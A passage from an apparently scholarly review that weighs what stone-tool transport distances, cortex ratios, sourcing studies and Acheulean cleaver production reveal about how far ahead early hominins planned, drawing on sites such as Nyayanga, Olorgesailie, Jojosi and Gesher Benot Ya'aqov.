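Even if stone travelled farther in one period than in another, people may not have made longer journeys. In *Forager Mobility and Lithic Discard Probability Similarly Affect the Distance*, Lin and Premo (2021) used a version of the model in which most moves are short but a few are very long. They varied how the forager moved and how likely it was to discard a piece. Changing either one had such a similar effect on how far stone ended up from its source that they consider it difficult, if not impossible, to separate the two using distances alone.

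In the worked example, a forager that drops a piece only every fourth move takes 400 moves to empty its bag, by which time it is typically about 23 cells from the source. A forager that drops a piece every move, but takes steps twice as long, gets equally far in 100 moves. Similarly, people whose tools stay sharp for longer will leave them farther from the source, even if they walk no more and plan no further ahead than before. Lin and Premo warn that this could mislead archaeologists studying the transition from the Middle to the Upper Palaeolithic, when toolmaking changed considerably.

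### Hammers that move from tree to tree

Unlike Brantingham's forager, which drops stone for no particular reason, chimpanzees in Taï National Park carry stone hammers to crack nuts, usually over short distances. Yet researchers have found hammers for especially hard *Panda* nuts as far as 2 km from the nearest known source of stone. Reeves, Proffitt and Luncz (2021), in *Modeling a primate technological niche*, tested whether short carries could add up to such distances.

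In their simulation, 100 primates wander at random over a grid of 250 by 250 cells containing nut trees and sources of stone. When a primate comes to a tree, it looks for stone within two cells. If it finds a source or a usable hammer, it carries the stone to the tree, cracks nuts and leaves the stone there. Each carry can be at most three cells long. Hammers sometimes break and lose weight during use, and become useless below 2 kg. Each run lasts 75,000 steps, and one step represents roughly the time it takes to crack nuts at a tree.

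In 95% of the simulations, hammers reached trees more than three cells from any source. A primate could carry a hammer left at one tree to the next, and another might later carry it to a third. The number of trees affected how far hammers travelled much more than the number of sources did. Where trees were scarce, hammers got stuck after a few cells because no other tree was nearby. They spread farthest where old trees died and new ones grew nearby, since the new trees closed some of the gaps. Hammers also needed to last, and each could survive between 171 and 835 uses.

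These carries also produced distance decay, with fewer and smaller hammers farther from the sources. No primate planned beyond cracking the nuts in front of it, and many animals could have carried the same hammer. The distance between a stone and its source may therefore be the total of many short trips by different individuals over generations.

Reeves and colleagues tentatively suggest that some of the stone at Oldowan sites could have spread this way. But they note that Oldowan flakes and cores may not have lasted as long as a chimpanzee's hammer, and that nobody knows whether the foods hominins processed with tools were close enough together. Their simulation is therefore a more convincing explanation for heavy pounding stones than for sharp flakes.

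### But nobody walks at random

An obvious objection to the neutral model is that real foragers know where they are going. Brantingham anticipated this, and Oestmo, Janssen and Marean (2016) tested it in *Testing Brantingham's Neutral Model* by measuring how long the simulated forager went without stone. When sources were scattered at random, as in the original model, the forager went without stone for 54 moves on average. Real sources usually occur in clusters, for instance along a stretch of coast, and with the strongest clustering the average rose to 1,919 moves. Even without clustering, Pop found that the forager's bag was empty about 35% of the time in the longer runs of the original model.

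People who depended on stone tools every day couldn't have lived like this. But Pop notes that archaeologists don't know how often early foragers needed stone. Real foragers could also pick up and reuse discarded pieces, which the simulated forager never does.

A more realistic forager also doesn't have to plan far ahead. Oestmo and colleagues simulated one that heads for the nearest source whenever its bag is empty. On average, it went without stone for between 4 and 12 moves, depending on how clustered the sources were. This forager has to know where to find stone, but it acts only after it has run out. Evidence that people didn't walk at random therefore isn't enough to show that they planned for the next day.

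The objection also matters less if archaeologists use the model as a baseline, as Brantingham intended. An archaeologist who claims that people selected their stone has to show that the stone found at a site differs from what random movement would produce, and this comparison is useful even if nobody moved at random. *A Formal Modeling Approach to Understanding Stone Tool Raw Material Selection* (Oestmo 2017) made such a comparison for Pinnacle Point, a group of Middle Stone Age sites on the South African coast. It compared a model in which people walked at random and picked up whatever stone they came across with one in which they chose the stone that gave them durable cutting edges for the least effort.

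Oestmo concluded that people at Pinnacle Point chose their stone strategically. In the earlier periods they used mainly quartzite because it took less time to find and fetch. From about 70,000 years ago they combined it with silcrete, another hard rock, stayed at the site longer or more often, and kept it stocked with stone. Choosing the nearest suitable stone requires only knowledge of the area. Stocking a site is better evidence of planning over days, because people bring in more stone than they need at the time.

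### Measurements that help to rule out chance

Distance alone is weak evidence of planning, but archaeologists can combine it with other measurements, such as the mass of the stone. If people used a piece at every stop, it should be small and worn by the time it has travelled far, like the hammers in Reeves and colleagues' simulation. Large, barely used pieces far from their source are harder to explain without planning, because somebody must have carried a heavy load past many opportunities to use it. Weighing the stone is more informative than counting pieces, since fifty small chips may come from one resharpened tool. Weighing is particularly useful at sites that depart from distance decay, such as Nyayanga.

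Another measurement uses *cortex*, the weathered outer surface of a block of stone. In *Modeling Relationships Between Space, Movement, and Lithic Geometric Attributes*, Davies, Holdaway and Fanning (2018) explain how to calculate a *cortex ratio*. Archaeologists divide the amount of cortex they find by the amount they estimate the original blocks had. A ratio below 1 means that cortex is missing, either because people took some away or because some of the stone arrived with its cortex already removed. A ratio above 1 means that people brought in extra cortex.

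At Rutherfords Creek in Australia, Davies and colleagues examined 25,388 artefacts from 97 patches of exposed ground. The average cortex ratio was 0.53, and all but two patches were below 1. Earlier research attributed this to people carrying off large flakes with cortex on them. The low ratios are good evidence that people moved stone, including pieces archaeologists never found. They are weaker evidence of planning, because Davies and colleagues' simulation shows that undirected movement can also change the ratio. The local supply of stone affects how much people bring in and take away.

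Archaeologists can learn more about the order of the work from the stage of flaking. If people gradually used up their stone as they travelled, distant sites should contain mainly worn cores and resharpened tools. If they prepared it at the source, those sites should lack the first flakes from the outside of the block but contain waste from the later stages. Preparing a block makes it lighter to carry and, as at Jojosi, suggests that people meant to use the stone elsewhere. Pop, Wilson and Browne describe a possible example in *Lithic raw material resource management and group mobility* (2022). It comes from the Bau de l'Aubesier, a rock shelter in south-eastern France where Neanderthals lived between about 200 and 100 ka. Waste with cortex, the stone's outer surface, is rare there, which suggests that they partly worked the stone where they found it. They did much of the later flaking in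 the shelter.

The Bau also provides strong evidence from *bypassed local stone*, meaning usable stone that people passed over in favour of stone from elsewhere. In Pop's run A, every cell contained stone from every source within 10 cells, because a forager that takes whatever it finds will eventually bring in some of everything nearby. At the Bau, most of the stone probably came from 8 to 13 km away, although there is good flint close by. About 120 known sources within the area that supplied the shelter seem to have contributed no stone. Some of them may have been inaccessible at times, but they are unlikely to have stayed so for the whole 100,000 years, because glaciers never covered the region and the landscape has changed little.

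Pop and colleagues conclude that the Neanderthals at the Bau chose their sources using a detailed knowledge of a large area. In their view, whether a source was worth visiting depended both on its quality and on what other stone people could reach from the shelter. This clearly differs from collecting at random. But a round trip of 16 to 26 km fits into a day, so the Neanderthals could have chosen their stone carefully without planning beyond that day.

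## How far stone was carried, from the Oldowan to the Middle Stone Age

The Neanderthals at the Bau could fetch stone and return the same day. Toolmakers in Kenya were carrying stone about as far at least 2.6 million years ago, while some people in the Middle Stone Age had stone from sources several days' walk away. Archaeologists have to know where each stone came from and how it reached the site before they can use these distances to measure how far ahead people planned.

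### Tracing a stone to its source

The simplest clue to a stone's source is its rock type. If a rock occurs only in one range of hills, a piece found elsewhere must have come from there, although a river may have carried it part of the way. Archaeologists therefore survey gravel beds as well as outcrops. Finestone and colleagues sampled 11 gravel beds on and around the Homa Peninsula in Lake Victoria, where Nyayanga lies. Streams run outwards from a mountain in the middle of the peninsula and keep out the rivers from the eastern highlands, so rocks from the highlands get no farther than the peninsula's edge. None of the 2,274 stones from the peninsula's gravels was a natural quartzite cobble suitable for toolmaking. An earlier survey had reported four pieces of quartzite from a gravel bed about 4 km from Nyayanga, but three had marks of pounding or flaking, so people had probably brought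 those three there.

Chemistry can often narrow down the source further, because outcrops of the same rock tend to contain different amounts of rare elements. In *x-ray fluorescence*, a machine fires x-rays at the stone, and each element gives off x-rays of a characteristic energy. The strength of each signal shows how much of that element the stone contains. The method doesn't damage the artefact. Finestone and colleagues tested 316 artefacts from Nyayanga this way and found strontium and zirconium the most useful for distinguishing sources. They plotted the two elements against each other and drew an ellipse for each source that should contain about 95% of its stones. Of 82 quartzite artefacts with usable readings, 70 fell inside the ellipse for the gravel at Oboro, 13 km from the site.

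It is not certain that hominins collected their quartzite at Oboro, because the gravel there is modern and gravels as old as Nyayanga are not exposed in the eastern highlands. Finestone and colleagues argue that modern gravel is a reasonable substitute because the same rivers have carried the same rocks since then. They are confident only that the stone travelled more than 10 km.

To show that a stone came from far away, archaeologists must also rule out closer sources. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *Did Acheulean hominins have long-distance obsidian trade?*, argues that this requires good sampling of the rocks across the whole region. For decades archaeologists cited four handaxes from Gadeb in Ethiopia, made of the volcanic glass obsidian, as evidence of transport over 100 km, although nobody had confirmed the source chemically. Even good chemical data may not show how far a stone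 was carried. *Human occupation of the Afroalpine Bale Mountains*, a study of much later obsidian in Ethiopia, reports that the best statistical matches for many pieces are volcanoes 170 to 270 km away. But it concludes that most of the obsidian came from unknown sources, which may be much nearer.

### Nearly whole cobbles at Nyayanga

Finestone and colleagues studied 401 artefacts from Nyayanga, 129 from excavations and 272 from the surface of the same layer. More than 70% were made of stone from beyond the peninsula. This figure includes quartz. The researchers could not trace the quartz chemically, but quartz cobbles large enough for most of the cores are rare nearby. Without the quartz, the share from beyond the peninsula would be just under half.

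The evidence from quartzite is stronger. Quartzite makes up only about a third of the artefacts but 53% of their weight (27 of 52 kg), because many of the pieces are large, with the average core weighing about half a kilogram. Distance decay would have left the quartzite scarce and worn down.

The cortex ratios also contradict that pattern. They were 0.82 for distant stone and 0.61 for local stone, so less of the weathered outer surface is missing from the stone carried farther. Hominins apparently brought cobbles from the east nearly whole and flaked them at Nyayanga. They also brought three cobbles from a distance and never used them, including two of quartzite weighing about 900 g each.

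Some of Nyayanga's quartzite may have travelled in stages, like the chimpanzee hammers at Taï. About 8% of the artefacts show damage from pounding, which is a lot for an Oldowan site, and a pounding stone can last through many trips. But a core that hominins used for cutting at every stop would have had little outer surface left after 13 km. Hominins may also have taken cobbles from a pile that others had left nearby. Finestone and colleagues think this unlikely, because sediment buried the area quickly and would soon have covered a pile.

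Hominins at Nyayanga therefore probably carried stone over long distances to use it later. The archaeologist Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo, who was not involved in the research, says in the Science News article *Ancient hominids made long road trips to collect stone for tools* that the find challenges the view that early Oldowan toolmakers behaved much like chimpanzees. Finestone thinks the hominins looked for good stone during extended foraging trips, which would be embedded procurement.

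Carrying stone 13 km doesn't require a plan for the next day, however. A hominin looking for food in the east could have picked up a good cobble and carried it to Nyayanga the same afternoon, because the stone near there was soft. The bonobo Kuno kept his tool for 14 hours, much longer than a 13 km walk takes. The hominins carried heavy objects farther than apes are known to, but they may not have thought further ahead.

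Nobody knows whether *Paranthropus* or early *Homo* made the tools. Finestone and colleagues suggest that both may have inherited toolmaking from a common ancestor. If they also inherited the habit of carrying stone this far, that habit must be older than the finds at Nyayanga.

At most other sites older than 2 Ma, hominins carried stone between a few metres and a few hundred metres. That doesn't mean they were less capable. At Gona and Hadar in Ethiopia, for example, nearby river gravels had plenty of good stone. Hominins on the Homa Peninsula had more reason to carry stone because the good stone was far from where they used it.

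### Kanjera South, 600,000 years later

Kanjera South, about 11 km from Nyayanga, dates to around 2 Ma. Braun, Plummer and colleagues (2008), in *Oldowan behavior and raw material transport*, traced its stone with x-ray fluorescence and found that the proportions of rock types differed significantly from what was available in the landscape. According to Plummer and Bishop (2016), in *Oldowan hominin behavior and ecology at Kanjera South, Kenya*, about 30% of the artefacts are made of rock from at least 10 to 13 km away. Experiments showed that flakes of this harder rock stay sharp much longer than flakes of local limestone.

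The toolmakers at Kanjera South used the distant rock more sparingly than the local rock. They got more cutting edge from the same volume of it, sometimes used large flakes as cores and occasionally resharpened a blunt edge. The site also has far too few cores to account for all its flakes. Plummer and Bishop infer that hominins carried cores with them and struck off flakes as needed.

This shows that the hominins valued the harder stone, but Nyayanga provides stronger evidence that hominins brought stone for later use. Someone who carried a core and struck a flake whenever there was something to cut would also arrive with a heavily worked core, and would only need to expect that a sharp edge would be useful again soon. The difference between the two sites more likely reflects the stage of the journey at which hominins passed through Kanjera South, or the tools they needed there, than a decline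 in planning over 600,000 years.

Hominins returned to Kanjera South repeatedly, probably over hundreds of years, and left tools in several layers of sediment about three metres thick in total. They butchered small antelopes there, worked wood and processed tubers. Plummer and Bishop conclude that toolmaking was very important in their daily lives. But habit is enough to meet a need that arises every day, so these repeated visits are not evidence of planning over several days.

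### From kilometres to nights

A person walking at 4.5 km per hour can cover 13 km and back in about six hours, which leaves several hours of tropical daylight to look for stone. An early hominin might have been slower, but even at 3 km per hour the round trip takes less than nine hours. The table shows the same calculation for other distances, assuming that people could walk for up to ten hours a day.

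| Distance to the source | Example | Walk one way | Fewest nights on a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | Chimpanzee hammers at Taï, after many carries | Under half an hour | 0 |
| 13 km | Nyayanga | 3 hours | 0 |
| 25 km | Nearer obsidian at Olorgesailie | 5½ hours | 1, or 0 with a very long day |
| 50 km | Obsidian at Olorgesailie | 11 hours | 2 |
| 95 km | Farthest obsidian at Olorgesailie | 21 hours | 4 |
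| 166 km | Obsidian at Sibilo School Road | 37 hours | 7 |

These are minimum times because published distances are often straight lines, while people have to walk around lakes and over hills, usually with children or a load. Hawks similarly estimates that walking 100 km takes two or three days one way.

But the table only shows how long one person would take to fetch the stone and return. A group that moves 10 km every few days could bring a core 50 km in a couple of weeks without choosing a destination more than a day away. Groups could also pass a core on when they met, so four groups with territories 25 km across could move it 95 km without anyone spending a night away from home.

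People may also have planned far ahead when they used nearby stone. Someone might make a knife from a pebble beside the camp for a hunt the following week, and archaeologists would record a transport distance of almost zero. A long distance makes a multi-day journey more plausible, but the number of nights in the table is not an estimate of how far ahead people planned.

### Obsidian at Olorgesailie

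The first relevant sites are in the Olorgesailie Basin in southern Kenya. *Long-distance stone transport and pigment use in the earliest Middle Stone Age* (Brooks, Yellen and colleagues, 2018) dates them to between about 320 and 295 ka. The toolmakers there prepared cores, made points and obtained stone from at least 25 to 50 km away. Rick Potts reports in *The onset of human innovation, social networks, and the use of color* that obsidian came from several directions and up to 95 km away. Stone for the basin's earlier handaxes came from no more than 5 km away.

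We don't know exactly when this change happened, because erosion destroyed the sediments at the artefact sites from between 499 and 320 ka (Bower 2018, *Ancient climate shifts may have sparked human ingenuity and networking*). People could have started using distant obsidian at any point in those 179,000 years. The makers are also unknown, because nobody has found hominin fossils with the Middle Stone Age tools. They may have been *Homo sapiens* or a close relative.

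At one site far from any obsidian source, over 1,400 of more than 3,400 artefacts (42%) are obsidian. By comparison, *Stone and water governed early human settlement of the desert* (Dellmour, Coco and colleagues, 2026) reports that sources more than 20 to 30 km away rarely supplied more than 5% of the stone at well-documented Middle Palaeolithic sites, and usually supplied 1 to 2%. Neutral models can explain a few pieces from 50 km away, but hardly a large collection at that distance. However, the 42% is a share of the number of pieces, and obsidian may make up much less of the total weight.

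Potts argues that groups exchanged the obsidian. If people had carried it all the way themselves, he reasons, they would have chipped it down to tiny fragments while using it on the journey, but some sites have enormous quantities. He considers this exchange the oldest hint of an expanded social network, and thinks that keeping up such distant contacts probably required language.

This is good evidence against people using obsidian as they wandered around with it, but it doesn't rule out special trips to fetch it. Someone who walked 50 km to bring obsidian home would have a good reason not to use it up on the way. The toolmakers at Nyayanga, more than two million years earlier, apparently carried cobbles for 13 km without flaking them much. They could have used other stone on the way, or arrived before they needed to cut anything.

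People may also have foraged over larger areas than before, as Potts and his colleagues suggest. They link the new tools to a climate in which it was hard to predict where food would be. A group that moved through the region over a year could have passed several obsidian sources and taken some from each. The fact that the obsidian came from various directions doesn't show that people traded either, since such a mixture can build up over many visits.

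These explanations differ in how much planning they require. A special trip to a source 50 km away would take at least two nights and would be clear evidence of multi-day planning. A group moving camp only needed to carry useful stone with it. Exchange might require little planning if someone handed over a piece of obsidian at a chance meeting, or much longer-term planning if they gave it away expecting help in the next drought, and the stone would look the same in either case.

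The amount of obsidian suggests that people often had more than they needed that day, whether they collected it or received it from others. Such a surplus makes some planning beyond that evening likely but doesn't prove it, since people may also keep a material simply because they like it.

### Does distant stone mean exchange?

At Sibilo School Road, another Kenyan site, obsidian makes up 43% of the artefacts and comes from sources 25, 140 and 166 km away. *The earliest long-distance obsidian transport* (Blegen 2017) dates the site to at least about 200 ka. Most of the obsidian came from the farthest source. This is the opposite of distance decay, and also differs from what we would expect if each group kept some of the obsidian and passed on the rest. People may have had a direct connection with the distant source, or preferred its obsidian for some other reason. They may also have arrived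 from the south already carrying it.

Blegen sees this transport as evidence that groups were interacting more. Hawks, discussing exchange in general, argues that a few finds that travelled 100 km don't show that trading networks were common among ancient people, even though recent toolmakers traded obsidian over long distances. His objection is more convincing for stray pieces than for Sibilo School Road, where distant obsidian makes up a large share of the tools. But fewer than ten well-dated sites in East Africa show how hominins lived between 400 and 130 ka, so nobody knows how unusual Sibilo School Road was.

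In the Kalahari, people repeatedly carried stone even farther. *Going the distance* (Nash, Coulson and Staurset 2016) traced silcrete at four Middle Stone Age sites in north-western Botswana to sources up to 295 km away. A direct walk home from the farthest source would take about a week. At this distance a special trip seems less likely than exchange or a series of camp moves, because stone has more opportunities to change hands on a longer journey.

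The same reasoning applies to much later finds. *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe* traces artefacts found in central Spain to sources in south-western France, 600 to 700 km away, and suggests that people exchanged them to strengthen ties with groups who could help in hard times. *Central Oregon obsidian from a submerged early Holocene archaeological site* describes obsidian that travelled from Oregon to Lake Huron, probably passed from person to person many times. It also notes that archaeologists find it notoriously difficult to tell exchange from the other ways mobile foragers obtained distant goods.

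Stone from about 50 km away may be better evidence of long individual journeys than stone from the greatest distances. Fetching it takes several days but doesn't require many groups to pass it along. Archaeologists would also need evidence from the source to show that people made a special trip for it.

### Special trips to Jojosi

Some of that evidence comes from Jojosi, where people worked hornfels about 500 m from large outcrops. The area covers roughly a square kilometre and is now full of erosion gullies. Will and colleagues date the sites they excavated there to about 220, 160 and 110 ka. The stone lies in thin patches, so dense that a cubic metre would contain between 200,000 and 2 million pieces. Most are tiny chips, and only 1,443 of the 20,853 artefacts from the five patches excavated in 2023 and 2024 are longer than 2 cm.

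The researchers fitted 353 of the larger pieces from all the sites back together into 123 groups. Pieces that fit together lay less than 30 cm apart, so they have barely moved since people worked there. The refitted groups show how people prepared and reshaped their cores, apparently to make large blades, most of which are missing. According to the University of Tübingen's *Early humans in South Africa were quarrying stone* (2026), several groups together can indicate the shape of the finished product people took away.

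Will and colleagues conclude that people came specifically for the hornfels. They found no other worked stone in the patches, even though dolerite, quartz and quartzite were available nearby and people elsewhere often used them. They also found no sign of a long stay. The only animal remains they recorded came from a single burned jaw of a large antelope or similar animal, with cut marks on two of the fragments.

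This rules out a lengthy camp at these spots, but doesn't fully rule out embedded procurement. A hunting party that stopped for an hour to knock some blades from a block would leave the same chips at Jojosi, while any bones from the hunt would be somewhere else. The area also had drinking water, plants and game, so people had other reasons to go there. The strongest argument for special trips is that people at Jojosi did much the same work, with the same rock, in three periods tens of thousands of years apart. People passing by chance would sometimes have stayed to make or repair a tool, or to eat a meal that left more bones than a single jaw.

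Will and colleagues also point to the millions of hornfels artefacts that cover the surface today, but these don't show that people visited often. The five excavated patches contain an average of about 290 larger pieces each. If the surface pieces came from similar patches, every million of them would require about 3,500 episodes of work, or roughly one every 30 years over 110,000 years. The true number of episodes could be much higher, since erosion has destroyed an unknown number of patches, but even several million surface pieces don't require regular expeditions.

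### Were special trips long trips?

A special trip to Jojosi for hornfels could have taken just a morning if people lived nearby, but they would have needed to plan for several days if they lived 60 km away. Archaeologists can't yet tell which is closer to the truth, because they know of no other excavated site within 150 km that has layers from the Middle Stone Age or earlier. Will and colleagues hope to find out where the blades went by looking for such sites and developing a chemical method for tracing hornfels.

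Until then, Jojosi is better evidence of how many steps people planned than of how far ahead they planned, because everything from choosing a block to leaving with the blades could have taken an hour.

The long use of Jojosi isn't evidence of planning over several days either. The university's president, Karla Pollmann, says the finds show an ability to organise activities across generations. But nobody at Jojosi needed to plan for a later generation. Children could learn from their parents where the hornfels was, and Will and colleagues suggest that the chips already on the ground made the place easier to recognise. Some pieces show two stages of weathering, which means people reworked stones that others had discarded long before. People could have kept coming back for 110,000 years even if they planned each visit only that morning.

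Will and colleagues consider Taramsa, in Upper Egypt, the only comparable record in Africa. Mishra's *Chert Quarrying, Lithic Technology and a Modern Human Burial* describes it as an outcrop of chert gravel. From about 166 to 60 ka, people dug ditches and pits there to reach good cobbles. As at Jojosi, there is no evidence that they stayed for long or did much else.

Digging adds another step to the plan, because the diggers at Taramsa, unlike someone picking up a cobble from the surface, had to expect chert they could not yet see. But a few people can dig a shallow pit in an afternoon. To show that the work took longer, archaeologists would need evidence that people left a pit unfinished and returned another day to extend it.

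Underground mines would be stronger evidence than flint collected from far away that people persisted with a goal, because a large mine is hard to dig in one day and a half-finished shaft provides no stone. According to *Palaeolithic chert exploitation in the limestone stretch of the Egyptian Nile Valley*, people in the valley were digging vertical shafts and galleries by about 35,000 years ago, much later than the first pits at Taramsa.

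### Lakes without stone in Arabia

If people could plan for several days, they should have been able to bring stone to places that had none. Dellmour and colleagues looked for signs of this in the Rub' al Khali, a sand sea of about 650,000 km² in southern Arabia. Lakes formed there in wet periods, including several between about 122 and 67 ka, when people were living around the edges of the desert. The researchers travelled about 1,500 km through the interior and examined 125 localities. They found lake deposits at 55 of them, but no stone tools anywhere. They found stone suitable for tools only at the two ends of the route, and the nearest known outcrops were more than 200 km from the surveyed lakes.

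The researchers then compared 363 known sites across Arabia with maps of water and rock. They found that 57% of the land near water had no suitable stone. A model that used both water and stone predicted site locations better than one that used only water. Given a real site and a random location, the combined model scored the real site higher about 77% of the time, compared with 70% for the water-only model.

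Dellmour and colleagues conclude that people depended on having water and stone in the same area. They could carry a few finished tools long distances, but not enough to supply a community that made tools every day. People at Kůlna, a site in Moravia, seem to have managed without good local stone, but their nearest source was only 10 km away. Bringing stone 200 km into the Rub' al Khali would have taken about five days each way.

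The lack of tools does not show that these people were unable to plan a ten-day trip. The lakes also returned after the last ice age, when people could certainly plan over many days, and the survey found no tools from that period either. Fetching stone from so far away may not have been worth it when there were better places to live. Small parties could also have crossed the desert with a few tools and taken them home. The researchers searched about 43 km² around the former lakes, less than 0.01% of the sand sea, and could easily have missed traces of a short visit.

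## What Acheulean tools show about planned sequences of work

Some Acheulean tools took many decisions to make, and the early ones limited what the toolmaker could do later. Picking up a good cobble and carrying it away takes only one or two decisions. Acheulean tools of this kind are therefore better evidence than transported stone of how many dependent steps hominins could manage, but weaker evidence of how many days ahead they planned, because a toolmaker can finish a long series of steps in an afternoon.

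The typical Acheulean tool is the handaxe, a large stone with flakes struck from both faces to give a cutting edge around much of its outline. A cleaver is similar but ends in a broad, sharp edge like a chisel's. Hominins made both about 780,000 years ago at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a lakeshore site in the northern Jordan Valley where they lived on and off for some 100,000 years. *Evaluating the intensity of fire at the Acheulian site* describes 15 layers there that are rich in remains and little disturbed by natural processes.

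### Making a basalt cleaver

In *Expert cognition in the production sequence of Acheulian cleavers*, Herzlinger, Wynn and Goren-Inbar (2017) examined 168 cleavers from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel. They combined the results with earlier research on the site's cores and waste to reconstruct how people made the cleavers.

| Step | What the toolmaker did | What this determined |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a slab | Found a basalt slab and hammerstones of several sizes | How large the core and its flakes could be |
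| Shaping a giant core | Broke up the slab and flaked a piece of it into a core | The upper face of the flake to come |
| Striking a large flake | Knocked a flake off the prepared surface | The lower face, and with it the cutting edge |
| Checking the flake | Judged whether its shape was good enough | Whether to stop or go on |
| Trimming | Thinned the thick end and the sides | The outline and weight, but not the cutting edge |

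A cleaver's cutting edge is the line where the upper and lower faces of the flake meet. The upper face was part of the core's surface before the flake came off, and the blow that removed the flake created the lower face. Toolmakers didn't sharpen this edge afterwards, so they had to prepare the core to produce a flake that ended in a thin wedge. Someone making a handaxe could correct more at the end, because the final flaking formed much of its edge.

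Toolmakers at the site got a suitable upper face in several ways. Herzlinger and colleagues could classify 125 of the cleavers, and on 50 of them the upper face has the scar of an earlier flake struck from the core. Toolmakers probably made most of the others by the Kombewa method. The toolmaker first knocks off a very large flake, whose inner face bulges slightly, then uses it as a core and strikes a second flake from the bulge. The second flake is convex on both sides, and its two faces meet in a sharp edge.

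On 28 cleavers the upper face is unworked near the edge, and 26 of these are certain or possible Kombewa flakes. On the other 47, people flaked most of the upper face but left a patch of the original surface beside the edge. This patch is usually slightly convex, so Herzlinger and colleagues think that these were Kombewa flakes too, which would bring the Kombewa method's share to 60%.

### When did the toolmaker decide on a cleaver?

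Herzlinger and colleagues conclude that toolmakers had decided to make a cleaver by the time they broke up the slab. They argue that only two methods at the site, Kombewa and Levallois, gave flakes with a suitable end. In the Levallois method, the toolmaker shapes the surface of a core so that one blow removes a flake of the intended form. They also contrast the toolmakers with chimpanzees, which make or choose a tool for the task in front of them and then abandon it. In their view, the cleaver was itself the goal, much as someone today buys a kitchen knife without a particular task in mind.

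But toolmakers could have chosen which tool to make after striking the flakes. They might have prepared a giant core just to get large flakes, then made cleavers from those with a good straight end and handaxes from the rest. The finished cleavers would look the same. Archaeologists would also miss failed attempts at cleavers, because a cleaver by definition has an unretouched edge. If a toolmaker rescued a badly shaped flake by flaking its end, archaeologists would probably classify it as a handaxe. Comparing the flakes used for the two tools might help, but handaxes were flaked so much more that their original form is often harder to recognise.

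Even on this account, the toolmaker had to choose a slab and shape a core before getting any large flakes, and none of that work was useful by itself. Simple repetition is also unlikely to explain this work. *Experimental Insights into the Cognitive Significance of Early Stone Tools* discusses how some of the earliest toolmakers could produce distinctive cores by following a rule, such as turning the stone over after each blow, without watching the shape that emerged. A cleaver, however, required different kinds of flaking in a set order. According to *Skill and efficiency in Acheulian giant core reduction*, toolmakers often adapted their flaking to the rock and shape of each boulder, which a fixed series of blows would not allow.

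Herzlinger and colleagues compare the cleaver makers to modern experts such as blacksmiths, who have learned their procedures so well that seeing or touching something can bring a whole routine to mind. This explains how the toolmakers could carry out so many steps without working each one out afresh. An experienced toolmaker may therefore have needed less forethought than one would expect from the number of steps.

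### Nearby basalt and flint from outside the valley

Toolmakers also had to decide where to get their stone. In 2026 the geologists Tzahi Golan and Yoav Ben Dor and the archaeologist Naama Goren-Inbar published a chemical comparison of the site's basalt tools with lava flows in the area. Because faulting and sediment have buried some flows since people lived there, the researchers also sampled basalt from a borehole. According to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Ancient hominins demonstrated long-term planning in tool production nearly 800,000 years ago*, many tools matched sources close to the site, some within about a kilometre. The giant cores matched nearby basalt especially well, while some cleavers matched none of the sampled surface flows.

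The researchers infer that people looked for particular basalt to make cleavers. That is plausible, but giant cores are so heavy that people would probably have used them near their source anyway. The unidentified source of the cleavers could also have been just as close, since many lava flows have eroded away or been buried. The mismatch between the basalt of the cleavers and that of the giant cores suggests that people struck some cleaver flakes elsewhere, left the cores behind, and brought only the flakes or finished tools to the lake.

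The university calls this "long-term planning" partly because several layers show that people made the same choices over tens of thousands of years. But, as at Jojosi, people could have kept up a long tradition without planning beyond the same evening.

The flint handaxes came from farther away. Finkel, Bar and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for sophisticated raw material procurement strategies during the Lower Paleolithic*, report that the valley had no flint suitable for handaxes. They compared the chemical composition of possible sources with that of handaxes from Gesher Benot Ya'aqov and Ma'ayan Barukh, another site in the valley with more than 3,500 handaxes. They ground samples to powder and measured 40 elements, according to the Times of Israel's *Chip off the ol' block*. The nearest match for Gesher Benot Ya'aqov was a streambed about 8 km away. Finkel and colleagues think a large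 flint-working area at Dishon, 20 km to the west, is a more likely source, partly because both sites have almost none of the waste that making handaxes produces.

*Long-term flint procurement preferences and cultural stability* (2026) extended this research to 24 possible sources and three layers of the site. In all three layers, people preferred flint of the same geological age from sources 5 to 20 km to the west, although another kind of flint lay immediately to the north. The handaxes were chemically very similar, but the cores and the flakes from shaping handaxes varied more, which suggests that people finished some tools beside the lake using flint from several western sources.

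Finkel and colleagues see their results as evidence of special trips for stone. The missing waste supports only the narrower claim that people did much of the flaking before they reached the lake. A group could also have made handaxes at Dishon while passing through on its way there. Even a special trip might have taken only a day. Walking 20 km and back at 4.5 km per hour takes just under nine hours, which leaves time to make a handaxe but not much else.

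### Work divided between places

Refitting can show more directly where people did each part of the work. *15 Minutes Of Fame* (Hallos 2005) observed that archaeologists had mostly used it to find out how people took a stone apart, and less often to ask when and where. Some archaeologists had concluded that people made tools when they needed them and soon threw them away, because a modern toolmaker can produce a handaxe in about 15 minutes and many Acheulean sites contain mostly local stone, worked in fairly simple ways.

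A set of pieces that fit together usually records one person's work in one place, and the missing pieces show which stages happened elsewhere. Hallos compared such sets from several sites in north-western Europe and found that people commonly did only some of the stages at any one site.

This is good evidence against the idea that Acheulean toolmakers always made, used and dropped a tool on the same spot. But refitting shows the order of the work much better than the length of the breaks. A toolmaker who starts a handaxe at an outcrop, walks for ten minutes and finishes it beside a carcass leaves the same gap in the sequence as one who finishes it a week later.

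The stage at which people stopped working on a tool may be more informative than the gap before they resumed. If they took away a sharp tool and later struck more flakes from it, they may simply have noticed that it had gone blunt. A roughly shaped block without a good cutting edge is harder to explain as a series of short decisions, because carrying it is useful only if someone intends to finish it, though they might have finished it the same afternoon.

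Boxgrove, a site in southern England from about 500,000 years ago, shows how brief the work could be. Hosfield, Cole and McNabb report in *Less of a Bird's Song than a Hard Rock Ensemble* that one of its land surfaces was exposed for only 75 to 100 years. The remains at GTP-17, a spot on the site where people butchered a horse, show that individuals made handaxes there. Their immediate reason may well have been to cut up the horse. Bringing suitable stone would have required some foresight, but only for the few hours it took to find and butcher the animal.

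### Many steps do not need many days

Making a cleaver takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, but none requires waiting overnight, because basalt doesn't have to soak or dry between flakes. If the slab was a kilometre away, the walk took about a quarter of an hour. Shaping the giant core was heavy work and probably took longer than making an ordinary handaxe, but people could plausibly have gone from slab to finished cleaver in a day. Tasks with fewer steps can take longer. Salt cod needs few steps but can't be made in an afternoon, and some apes have kept a tool overnight with almost no preparation.

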